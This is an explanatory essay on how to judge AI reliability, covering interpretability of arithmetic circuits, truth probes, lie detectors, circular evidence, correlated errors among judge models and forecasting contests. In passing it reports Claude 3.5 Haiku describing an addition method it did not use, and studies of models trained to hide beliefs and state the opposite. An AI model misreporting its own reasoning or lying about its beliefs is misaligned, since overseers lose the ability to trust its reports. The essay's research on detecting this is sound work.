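
One circle would be enough in theory, but its scores are too close together to be reliable. The table shows scores on a slow circle (*k* = 1) and a fast one (*k* = 20). These speeds are only examples.

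| Distance from the right answer | Slow circle | Fast circle | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 6 | 0.945 | 0.925 | 1.870 |
| 17 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

The slow circle barely separates the right answer from its neighbour, and the fast circle barely separates it from a number 17 away. Together they score the right answer clearly above every wrong one, and the wrong answers with the next-highest scores are 6 away. Real networks of this kind use several circles, and the gap grows as more of them give the same answer a high score.

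Nanda and colleagues confirmed the method by examining the network's weights, the numbers set in training, and by removing the contributions of particular circles. They also found that the circuit grew gradually while the network was still relying on memorised sums. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on their work, notes that the parts of the network responsible for the sudden improvement on new sums appear before it happens. So for a time the network contained evidence of a general method that its test score didn't reflect.

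A general procedure justifies broader trust than the preeclampsia connections do, because it applies to sums that nobody has tested. With 113 numbers there are only 12,769 sums, so anyone could check all of this network's answers. Evidence about procedures is more valuable when there are too many cases to check.

An explanation of how a network produces its answers applies only to the network that researchers have examined. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. Researchers may therefore need to investigate two networks separately even if both have perfect scores.

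### One adder for months, days and hours

Language models contain machinery similar to that of a network trained only on sums. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that the model represents the months in a circle, which suggested that it might answer this question by moving six places around the circle.

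To find the month six months after August, the system treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same adder for ordinary sums, days of the week and hours. The adder works with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic rather than a calendar.

The main evidence comes from moving activations between prompts. When the researchers moved the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved activations from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never answered the sum with a month.

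Most of the adding takes place in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one part of the model's eighteenth layer. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24% when the researchers switched off these 28, but only to 86% when they switched off all the other neurons in that part instead.

Queloz and Beckmann treat this as a circuit that supports trust across many kinds of question, as long as the model keeps using it and it controls the answer. That condition matters here because the model names the right month only 82% of the time when asked for a month up to a year ahead, and it errs mostly when the answer falls after December. Feucht and colleagues transplanted activations from questions the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", and found the correct sum (here, 30) in 63% of these interventions. So the adder had often worked, and the model failed later, when it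 converted the sum into a month.

The adder is therefore a reason to expect the model to get the sum right, but not the month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the conversion works, and they tested only one model and only questions that count forwards. They also found that the model can't reliably do clock arithmetic when explicitly asked to, even though questions about months require the same operation.

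### Many mechanisms at once

Queloz and Beckmann think such mismatches are normal in language models. They compare a model to a jury whose members are replaced every morning. Each new group reads the notes on the table and adds its own. Some jurors are experts, others judge witnesses by their manner, and nobody is in charge, but on the last day the jury has to give one verdict. Queloz and Beckmann use the term polyphony to mean that many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each of a model's answers.

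When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is correct, but they found no sign that the model had used it.

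Separate mechanisms produced the answer and the explanation, so either could fail without the other. Queloz and Beckmann argue that one success is therefore weak evidence of general competence in a language model. A success may also come from a poor mechanism that happens to work. They cite a study in which GPT-2, an early language model, learned to reliably tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. It did this partly by using actors' names, and swapping a name often reversed its classification.

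Failures are just as hard to interpret, because worse mechanisms may override a good one. Some models have a circuit that checks whether an argument is logically valid, but mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the argument's claims can override that circuit. In another study, models failed to balance brackets, and strengthening their more reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. Similarly, the taxi model discussed earlier had a good map but lost track of its position on the map.

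Even someone who can see the mechanisms may draw the wrong conclusion. Finding a crude rule of thumb doesn't prove that the model lacks a sound method, since the rule may be part of one, as the estimate of 92 is. Finding that one known circuit is idle doesn't prove that the model has stopped using a sound method either, since another circuit may perform the same task. When researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a circuit that could perform a certain task, they found several with little overlap.

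Queloz and Beckmann therefore propose that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its answer comes from "sound circuitry", internal parts whose relations match those that matter in the subject. These parts must be present, the case must activate them, the model must apply them correctly, and they must control the answer. The parts can differ from one case to the next, so understanding doesn't have to be in one place.

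One objection is that human brains also contain many parallel processes. Queloz and Beckmann accept this, but reply that people's abilities occur together often enough for the usual inferences to work. A more serious difficulty is deciding which circuitry is sound. Lindsey and colleagues could tell that the route through preeclampsia was sound because medical textbooks describe the disease. If a doctor consults a model because nobody knows what her patient has, she can't compare the model's connections with the real ones. Internal evidence is most useful when people already know how the subject works but can't test every case.

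Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that leading models are also too large for anyone to reverse-engineer completely. They suggest combining partial evidence about particular tasks with tests on new cases and altered wording.

### Looking for truth inside a model

Researchers have also looked for a signal of truth that applies to any subject. If a model's activations differed consistently between true and false statements, a probe could check a medical answer without using any medical knowledge.

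A linear probe calculates

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b)$$

where **h** is the list of activations for a statement, **w** is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and *σ* squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers run many statements that they have labelled true or false through the model. They adjust **w** and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones, leaving the model itself unchanged. Then they test the probe on statements it hasn't seen, preferably about another subject.

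Levinstein and Herrmann did this with LLaMA 30b, an early open model, using slightly more complex probes. They trained each probe on six subjects, such as cities and inventions, and tested it on a seventh. The probes' accuracy at the model's last layer ranged from 72.2% to 97.0%, which looks like good evidence of a general signal.

They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts fell from 82.6% to 40.8%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 17%, so the negation did affect the probes' answers, but far too little. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts to just 52.6%.

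The probes had evidently learned something that usually accompanies truth, like a shortcut in an ordinary benchmark. Levinstein and Herrmann list candidates, such as being commonly believed, appearing in textbooks or being easy to verify online. These are hard to rule out because researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of those are also in textbooks.

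Another method avoids labels altogether. It uses pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and trains the probe to minimise

$$(1 - p^{+} - p^{-})^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

where *p⁺* is the probe's output for the statement and *p⁻* its output for the negation. The first term penalises outputs that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises indecision. But a probe that gives every statement without a "not" a 1 and every statement with one a 0 also achieves a perfect result. On Levinstein and Herrmann's data, the probes consistently found this useless solution, although the method includes a step meant to prevent it, and their accuracy was no better than chance.

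A probe can fail even when the model contains the information. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish probe failure from missing information by training new probes on the altered statements instead of reusing old ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the new probes did as well on negated statements as on the originals. This suggests that the earlier probes failed on negation because of what they had learned, rather than because the model lacked the information, although the two studies used different models.

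The damage was greater when Haller and colleagues added typing errors, translated statements into French and Spanish, or rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. Even new probes were then worse at separating true statements from false ones. This happened across ten models, and the decline was about as steep for questions the model had originally answered correctly as for the whole set.

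They conclude that the models' knowledge is itself brittle and depends on how closely a statement resembles the training text. That is plausible, but the models may also have had trouble reading the garbled statements, and rewording may put the information in a form that these probes can't detect. The comparison also used the models' answers to the original questions, so it doesn't show whether the models could still answer the altered ones.

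### True, false or neither

Most of these probes classify every statement as either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that this is a mistake, because a model may have no information about whether a statement is true. One of their examples is "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia", in which both the drug and the disease are invented. A probe with only these two labels still classifies it as true or false, often with high confidence.

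Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define the categories by how strongly the model's stored information supports a statement. A statement counts as true for the model if its support reaches a certain threshold, as false if the support for its negation does, and as neither if both fall short. This differs from truth in the ordinary sense, because a correct statement about a town that never appeared in the training text would count as "neither" for the model.

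They trained three probes, one for each category, and combined them. Across 16 open models, they found a third signal distinct from those for truth and falsehood. The signal for falsehood also wasn't simply the reverse of the signal for truth, as a probe with a single direction assumes. Common probes were unreliable and in some settings did worse than asking the model.

The third signal may just indicate unfamiliar names, since the "neither" statements were all about invented things. It could still help a system abstain, but it wouldn't cover disputed claims about familiar things.

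Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained a probe on models' activations to separate true statements from all others. They then retrained it with some of the other statements relabelled as true. When they relabelled invented but plausible statements about things the models had never encountered, up to 40% of the probe's verdicts changed. When they instead relabelled statements from well-known fiction, such as one placing SpongeBob's home town in the Pacific Ocean, at most 8.2% changed. The activations were the same each time, so the difference suggests that the models represent familiar fiction as further from fact than the invented statements.

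### When a model doesn't use the signal

A successful probe proves only that someone can extract information from the activations. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor can forecast prices correctly by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle neither believes those forecasts nor acts on them.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for when a pattern of activations represents something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the model must use the pattern in its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the thing. Probing tests the first condition, but testing the second requires an intervention. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a probe can find the twelve-month circle in the activations, but the transplants indicate that the model adds months elsewhere, not by moving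 around the circle.

A probe also has an accuracy score, which has the same problems as any other. Suppose a medical system gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and a probe correctly judges 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. It will flag 45 of the 50 errors, but also 95 correct answers, so about two-thirds of its warnings will be false alarms. It is still useful as a filter, because only 5 of the 860 answers it doesn't flag are wrong. These figures hold only if the probe performs as well in the hospital as it did in testing.

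Recent studies of lie detectors, probes meant to reveal when a model says something it "believes" to be false, give little support to that assumption. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when the test compared right and wrong answers from the same character.

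In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and say the opposite. Probes that had worked on models prompted to lie did much worse on these. The best detector was a judge model that read the written reasoning, with an accuracy of 82% when true and false answers were weighted equally. Part of its advantage came from how Cooney selected the test models, which included using their written reasoning to confirm what they believed.

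## Avoiding circular evidence of reliability

The most accurate of the lie detectors just described was a language model, so anyone who relies on it needs evidence that it is reliable too. If that evidence is another model's approval, they also need evidence that the second model is reliable. Evidence of a system's reliability can look exactly like a good track record and still be circular, if it already relies on that system or on another source that makes the same mistakes.

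### A gauge with a perfect record

In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) retells a story that the philosopher Jonathan Vogel told in 2000 about Roxanne, a driver who wants to know whether her fuel gauge is reliable. She can find out how much fuel she has only by looking at the gauge. On the first day it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She also sees that the gauge reads "full", so she concludes that it is right. On the second day it reads "¼", and she concludes in the same way that it is right. After ten days she has a record of ten correct readings out of ten, and she infers that the gauge is reliable.

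In the story the gauge really is reliable, so everything Roxanne believes is true. Her mistake is to use a procedure that could not have shown the gauge to be wrong. A gauge stuck on "full" would also have scored ten out of ten, so the likelihood ratio of her perfect record is 1, and it should not change her confidence in the gauge. She could have made an independent check with a dipstick, which doesn't share the gauge's errors and could have given a different reading.

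Barnett's second example is Raymond, who visits an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves incorrectly, and fools at random. Raymond asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", and the stranger says yes. A knave would also have said yes, and so would half of the fools. If Raymond started out thinking the three kinds equally likely, he should now think there is a 40% chance that the stranger is a knight, 40% that he is a knave and 20% that he is a fool. Repeating the question would help Raymond rule out fools, but it would never distinguish knights from knaves. Asking whether two and two make four would distinguish them immediately, because Raymond already knows the answer.

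Someone who asks a chatbot whether its answers are reliable is in Raymond's position. A model's stated confidence can be informative, but only after someone has checked it against answers known to be right, as in calibration tests.

### Can circular reasoning justify anything?

Hardly anyone thinks Roxanne has learned that her gauge is reliable, but philosophers disagree about where she goes wrong. Barnett thinks Roxanne goes wrong at the first step, because she had no right to believe the reading unless she already had some reason to think the gauge was reliable.

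Other philosophers want to allow people to trust a source they haven't checked, such as a stranger giving directions. They have to find the mistake in a later step of the reasoning, which is hard because those steps look sound. For example, if the tank is full and the gauge reads "full", then the gauge is right. A philosopher who says Roxanne knows the first two facts but not the conclusion has to give up closure, the principle that people know whatever they can see follows from what they know.

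Melchior, in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, argues that every solution has a serious drawback. We can accept that Roxanne's procedure gives her knowledge, give up closure, or insist that nobody can learn from a source without first knowing that it is reliable. The last option leads to scepticism, since we would need a second source to confirm that the first is reliable, a third to confirm the second, and so on. Checking one thermometer against another doesn't end the regress, because both might be wrong in the same way. According to Barnett, James Van Cleve has argued that we may have to accept reasoning like Roxanne's to avoid scepticism.

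For some sources of belief, all evidence of reliability may be circular. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, gives the example of checking someone's report of a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Going to look uses sight to check sight, and so does taking a photograph, because somebody has to look at it. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use that source. He thinks it plausible that perception, memory and reasoning are all basic.

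Alston concludes that a circular argument can still justify a belief in the reliability of the senses. Suppose that seeing a goldfinch justifies believing that one is there, as long as there is no particular reason for doubt. Then a person can collect many such justified beliefs before considering whether perception is reliable, and use them as evidence that it is. Alston accepts that the argument could never persuade someone who really doubted the senses, since that person would also reject the evidence.

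Even if this works for eyesight, it does not follow that it works for Roxanne, whose procedure had no way of recording an error. Testing the senses by means of the senses is circular, but it can still reveal errors. In Alston's example, 97% of the perceptual beliefs turn out to be true and 3% false. One look can contradict another, as when the goldfinch turns out on closer inspection to be a leaf.

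AI systems are mostly not basic sources, meaning that their reliability can usually be checked without relying on them. A doctor can compare a system's diagnosis with a biopsy, so she can reject a circular argument for the system's reliability without settling whether circular arguments ever justify anything. The biopsy check still relies on human perception, but so does everything else she knows about her patients.

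### Counting unchecked answers as right

A record that includes unchecked answers is the form of circular evidence closest to Roxanne's. Suppose a hospital used a diagnostic system on 100 patients. Doctors checked 50 of the diagnoses and found 45 correct (90%). Nobody has complained about the other 50, so the hospital counts them as correct and reports 95 successes in 100 cases.

If *a* is the accuracy on the checked answers and *c* is the share of answers that someone checked, the reported accuracy is

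$$1 - c\,(1 - a)$$

The system looks better when the hospital checks a smaller share of its diagnoses. If the hospital had checked 50 diagnoses out of 1,000 with the same result, it would have reported 99.5%. In the original case, the hospital knows only that between 45 and 95 of the 100 diagnoses were right.

If the hospital chose the 50 checked cases at random, its best estimate of the system's accuracy is 90%, with a margin of about 8 points. If doctors checked the diagnoses that looked odd to them, the true figure is probably higher, because they looked where errors were most likely. But it could be lower if the system's worst mistakes look the most convincing.

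### Choosing the similar cases

Queloz and Beckmann pointed out that a doctor can't tell which past patients are relevantly similar to her current patient without knowing the diagnosis. If she uses the model's answer to choose those past patients, she assumes the answer is right in order to find out whether to trust it.

The error can be large. Suppose the model diagnoses disease A, and the doctor looks up its record on patients with A and finds that it recognised 98 out of 100. But the model also diagnosed A in 60 out of 100 patients who had a similar disease, B. So of the 158 patients it diagnosed with A, only 98, or 62%, had the disease.

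The doctor needs the 62% figure, and she can find it without knowing what her patient has. She has to group past patients by things she already knows about her own patient, such as symptoms, test results and the model's answer, rather than by disease. This avoids the circularity, but the more unusual the patient, the fewer past cases will match, and doctors are especially likely to ask for help with unusual patients.

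### Defining an ability by its test

A developer who defines "reasoning" as whatever a certain benchmark measures can cite a high score on it as proof that a model reasons, and no result could show that the benchmark measures the wrong thing. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, thinks whole fields can fall into this circle without anyone stating such a definition. Researchers treat success on a benchmark as evidence of an ability, build systems that succeed on it, and gradually come to understand the ability as what those systems do. He distinguishes this from leaked test questions and from the familiar problem of people learning to exploit a measure, which makes the measure less accurate but doesn't change what researchers mean by the ability.

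As a remedy, he proposes that researchers state the ability they are claiming, explain the theory behind it, and work out what a system would need in order to have it, before asking whether the benchmark could distinguish such a system from one that gets the same score in another way. He applies this to a 2026 proposal by Dupoux and colleagues for machines that learn on their own after release. He objects that a measure such as how quickly a system learns a task would not show whether it learns by responding to its surroundings, as some of the theories they cite require.

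Some abilities can reasonably be defined by a test. Being good at chess just means being good at winning chess games, whatever mechanism is responsible. Someone who thinks performance is enough could say the same about learning, and accuse Kalaitzidis of building his own theory into the definition of learning. The circularity is harmful when people define a word by a test and then use it in its ordinary, wider sense. For example, a hospital told that a model "reasons" will expect more from it than success on one benchmark.

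### Graders that make the same mistakes

AI answers are often too long or too numerous for people to grade, so developers use judge models to grade them. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the system, its favorable grades are circular evidence of reliability, even if a different company built the judge.

Suppose two systems each get 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. How often they agree depends on how far their errors overlap.

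| Their errors | Questions on which they agree | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| always coincide | 100% | 80% |
| are independent | 68% | 94% |
| never coincide | 60% | 100% |

If the errors are independent, both systems are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%. The perfect agreement in the table adds no evidence, because in that case the second system only repeats the first. Agreement is good evidence only when the two systems could easily have disagreed about a wrong answer.

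A judge's errors can also turn a ranking upside down. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this happens when a judge's answers serve as the key to yes-or-no questions and the systems it grades get everything right that the judge does, and more. Take a judge that is right on 80 of 100 questions:

| System | Right answers | Score against the judge's answers |
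|---|---|---|
| Copy of the judge | 80 | 100 |
| Slightly better system | 85 | 95 |
| Much better system | 90 | 90 |
| Perfect system | 100 | 80 |

A system loses a point on every question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong. Real systems don't fit the assumption exactly, so the effect is usually weaker. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, to grade ten leading models of 2024. Its grades badly disturbed the models' ranking but didn't reverse it.

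### How far models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

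The 33% is a low baseline, because examiners write some wrong options to be tempting, and people would also cluster on those. Wrong answer keys also add to the overlap, because two models that both give the true answer are counted as sharing an error, which happens more often with accurate models. So the figures probably overstate how many real mistakes the models share. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that judge models favour models similar to themselves.

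Some developers use a panel of judges from different companies, hoping that their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the key. To measure how many independent votes *k* judges are worth, Kohli used the formula

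$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

where *φ̄* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.391, which is about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%.

The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 290 of them (90.9%). Unanimity was still good evidence that an answer was right, but nine independent votes would have made it nearly certain. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are reasonable minority readings that the models share. Shared mistakes may be rarer on clearer questions.

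Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how two things combine to let a false claim slip past two models. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p₁* and *p₂*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, the two would agree in accepting 0.5% of false claims. If the second model accepted only false claims that the first also accepted, they would agree in accepting 5%, ten times as many.

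Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five datasets, using probes to read each model's verdict from its activations. With one type of probe, choosing two models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. They conclude that a checker's accuracy matters more than who made it. This may be less true of very accurate models. If two models had error rates of 10% and 5%, the same fall in correlation would reduce the share by about a quarter, from about 2.9% to 2.2%.

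They also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave the models pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both has made a mistake. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true claim too. The contradictions reveal those 6 errors, but the other 4 look like correct answers. Unlike Roxanne's check, this one can reveal errors, but passing it is weak evidence of reliability because a model can be consistently wrong.

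### Correcting a judge with human labels

Developers can keep using an imperfect judge if they measure its mistakes. People grade a small random sample of answers, the judge grades the same sample, and the comparison shows how often it is wrong in each direction. Suppose a system gave 1,000 answers, of which 950 were right, and the judge graded them like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
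| 950 right answers | 900 | 50 |
| 50 wrong answers | 10 | 40 |

The judge fails 90 answers, so a developer who believed it would report an accuracy of 91% instead of 95%. To correct this, let *J* be the share of answers the judge fails, *T* the share of wrong answers it catches, and *F* the share of right answers it fails by mistake. Then

$$\text{true error rate} = \frac{J - F}{T - F}$$

Here *J* is 9%, *T* is 80% and *F* is about 5.3%, which gives the correct error rate of 5%.

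Developers have to estimate *T* and *F* from the human sample. If people grade 200 answers, only about 10 will be wrong, so the estimate of *T* will rest on about 10 cases. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, account for this uncertainty when they test whether a system's error rate is below a set threshold. Their rule limits the risk of approving a system that should fail. They show that it works better than the human grades alone only if the judge is good enough.

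Using the judge in the table would make the estimate less precise. The 200 human grades alone would give the error rate to within about 3 points, while using the formula to correct thousands of the judge's verdicts would give a margin of about 4.4 points.

A better method combines the two sources, giving the judge's verdicts more weight the more closely they follow the human grades. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what any such method can achieve. If *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, even unlimited verdicts can't make the human sample worth more than

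$$\frac{1}{1 - r^2}$$

times its size. This holds for methods that are right on average and use random samples with pass-or-fail grades. They then prove that *r*² is at most ½ if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system it grades. In that case the human sample can at most double in value.

The table makes it possible to see why. The judge is right about 900 + 40 answers and the system is right on 900 + 50, so the judge is less accurate because 40 is smaller than 50. This means that most of the answers it fails are actually right. We can write *r*² as the product of two differences:

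$$r^2 = \left(\frac{40}{90} - \frac{10}{910}\right)\left(\frac{40}{50} - \frac{50}{950}\right) \approx 0.32$$

The first fraction is the share of failed answers that are really wrong. It can't exceed ½ if the judge is no more accurate than the system, and the second bracket can't exceed 1, so *r*² can't exceed ½. If the judge's verdicts tend to go against the truth, the same limit follows from the requirement that the judge be right at least half the time. For this judge the factor is about 1.5, so 200 human grades are worth about 300, and the margin shrinks from 3 points to 2.5.

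The paper's subtitle, that a judge model "won't beat twice the data", is therefore too general. A judge that caught 48 of the 50 wrong answers and failed only 8 right ones would be 99% accurate, and could make the human grades as useful as more than five times as many without a judge. Such a judge may be realistic where checking an answer is easier than producing one. In experiments on MMLU with pass-or-fail grades, Dorner and colleagues found gains of more than twofold only when leading models of the time graded a much weaker one. The twofold limit matters most for the newest systems, since no better model may exist to judge them.

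Later work has made modest improvements. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the human sample to set plausible ranges for *T* and *F*, and rules out estimates outside them. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. Making separate estimates for answers where the judge was more confident and those where it was less confident reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when human grades were scarce.

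Using a panel of judges increases the number of human grades needed. Seven judges who each pass or fail an answer can produce 128 patterns of votes, so 200 human grades provide fewer than two examples per pattern on average. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) compared simple ways of combining seven judges' verdicts with a table that estimates the right answer separately for every pattern. The simple methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, though the difference was clear in only 11.

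Correcting a judge model for a suspected bias without human grades can make the judge worse. Judge models often give long answers higher scores, and adjusting for length is meant to correct this. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that the adjustment made the judge worse at finding the best summaries in SummEval, a set of graded summaries where people also gave longer ones higher scores. The adjustment also slightly worsened results on the Nectar dataset, but Nectar's reference ranking came from GPT-4, which also rewards detail. That result therefore shows only that the adjusted judge agreed less with another judge.

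### What a machine-checked proof settles

In mathematics, a check can be independent of every language model. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption in computer science. The hypothesis said that the time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The problem is to decide whether the variables in a certain kind of logical formula can be set to "true" or "false" so that the whole formula is true. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the proof came in a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, had checked.

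Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. Who wrote the proof and how convincing it sounds don't affect the check, so people can accept the result without trusting the AI. If a model submitted a thousand faulty proofs and one valid one, Lean would accept only the valid one, so one accepted proof is not evidence that the model is usually right. Estimating how often it is right would require knowing how many attempts failed.

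Lean verifies only the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. For example, if the formal definition of running time had left out some of the computer's steps, the proof could be flawless and have no bearing on the hypothesis. Reading a few definitions is usually much easier than checking a long proof, so the remaining risk is small when experts have read the definitions.

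Whether anyone understands the proof is a separate question. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now requires each submission to include a video of an author explaining the work. The video can't replace a proof, since people also explain false results fluently. It tests only the human author, which leaves open whether the AI that found the proof understands it in any of the senses discussed earlier.

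### Forecasts and experiments

Few questions outside mathematics have formal proofs, but observed outcomes can settle some of them. When a system forecasts an election, for example, the result doesn't exist yet, so it can't have leaked into the training data, and it doesn't depend on a judge model's opinion.

AI systems have recently done very well on this kind of test. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won it before. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. Ben Wilson treats this as a statistical tie in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The gap was similarly small in the spring, but 20 points a year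 before that.

This is strong evidence that the best systems can forecast the kinds of events these contests cover, but it doesn't show that they understand what causes those events. A system could do well by copying other people's forecasts, if it has access to them, or by relying on how often such events happen. The winner of a large contest was probably also lucky, so results from several seasons are more convincing than one victory. The independence of the evidence also depends on who decides what happened. If the organisers use a language model to decide unclear cases, its errors could again coincide with those of the forecasters.

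Agreement among models is a poor substitute for waiting to see whether their forecasts come true. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula that Kohli used, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites earlier work for a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. However, any forecasters will err in the same direction when something surprising happens, so a fair comparison would need people to answer the same questions.

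Experiments let researchers test predictions without waiting for events to occur. Suppose a model picks 20 compounds out of 1,000 as likely to kill a certain bacterium, and 12 of them do so in the laboratory. The model's prediction doesn't affect whether the bacteria die, so the experiment is an independent check. But to know whether 12 is a good result, the chemists also have to test some compounds chosen at random. If 11 out of 20 random compounds also work, the model has hardly helped. Testing some of the compounds it rejected would also show how many effective ones it misses.

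People can bring the system's errors back into an experiment when they interpret the results. A pathologist who knows that the system has diagnosed cancer may lean towards the same answer when she examines a doubtful tissue sample, and the hospital will then record her agreement as a success for the system. She should write down her own diagnosis before she sees the system's.

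## Deciding whether to rely on a system in use

A hospital with good independent evidence about a system still has to decide what to let the system do. It can rely on the system for a task without trusting it. Relying on a system means letting its output affect what happens, with or without checks, while trusting it means accepting its answers as true without checking them. Suppose a system sets the order in which a radiologist reads the day's X-rays. The hospital relies on the system, because a bad order could delay an urgent case. But the radiologist reads every image and never has to accept the system's answer about any of them as true.

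Trusting what a person says usually involves assuming that they know the answer and are sincere. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus gives the example of believing a student who tells him that they are from Vermont. He argues that chatbots can't be trusted in this way because they have no beliefs in the usual sense. But people also believe an online shop's website when it lists an item as out of stock, without asking whether the website is sincere. Magnus asks whether a chatbot deserves even that much trust.

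### Judging a chatbot like any other source

People who read an unfamiliar claim online can consider who made it, whether it reads like the work of an expert, and whether it is plausible. They can also check whether other sources agree and whether the source is right about things they already know. Magnus argues that none of these methods works well for chatbots. For example, people who write like physicists usually know some physics, because they pick up the language while learning the subject, but a chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge.

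Magnus's best argument is about testing a source with questions one can already answer. This works with people because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where the questioner's does. In 2023 Magnus asked ChatGPT about the argument from inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science, and the answer could be pretty good. He then asked about the related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which only a handful of papers mention by that name, and the answers were often terrible. When asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, ChatGPT replied that it had no information. So the earlier questions, which seemed to establish its reliability, also led it to invent an answer.

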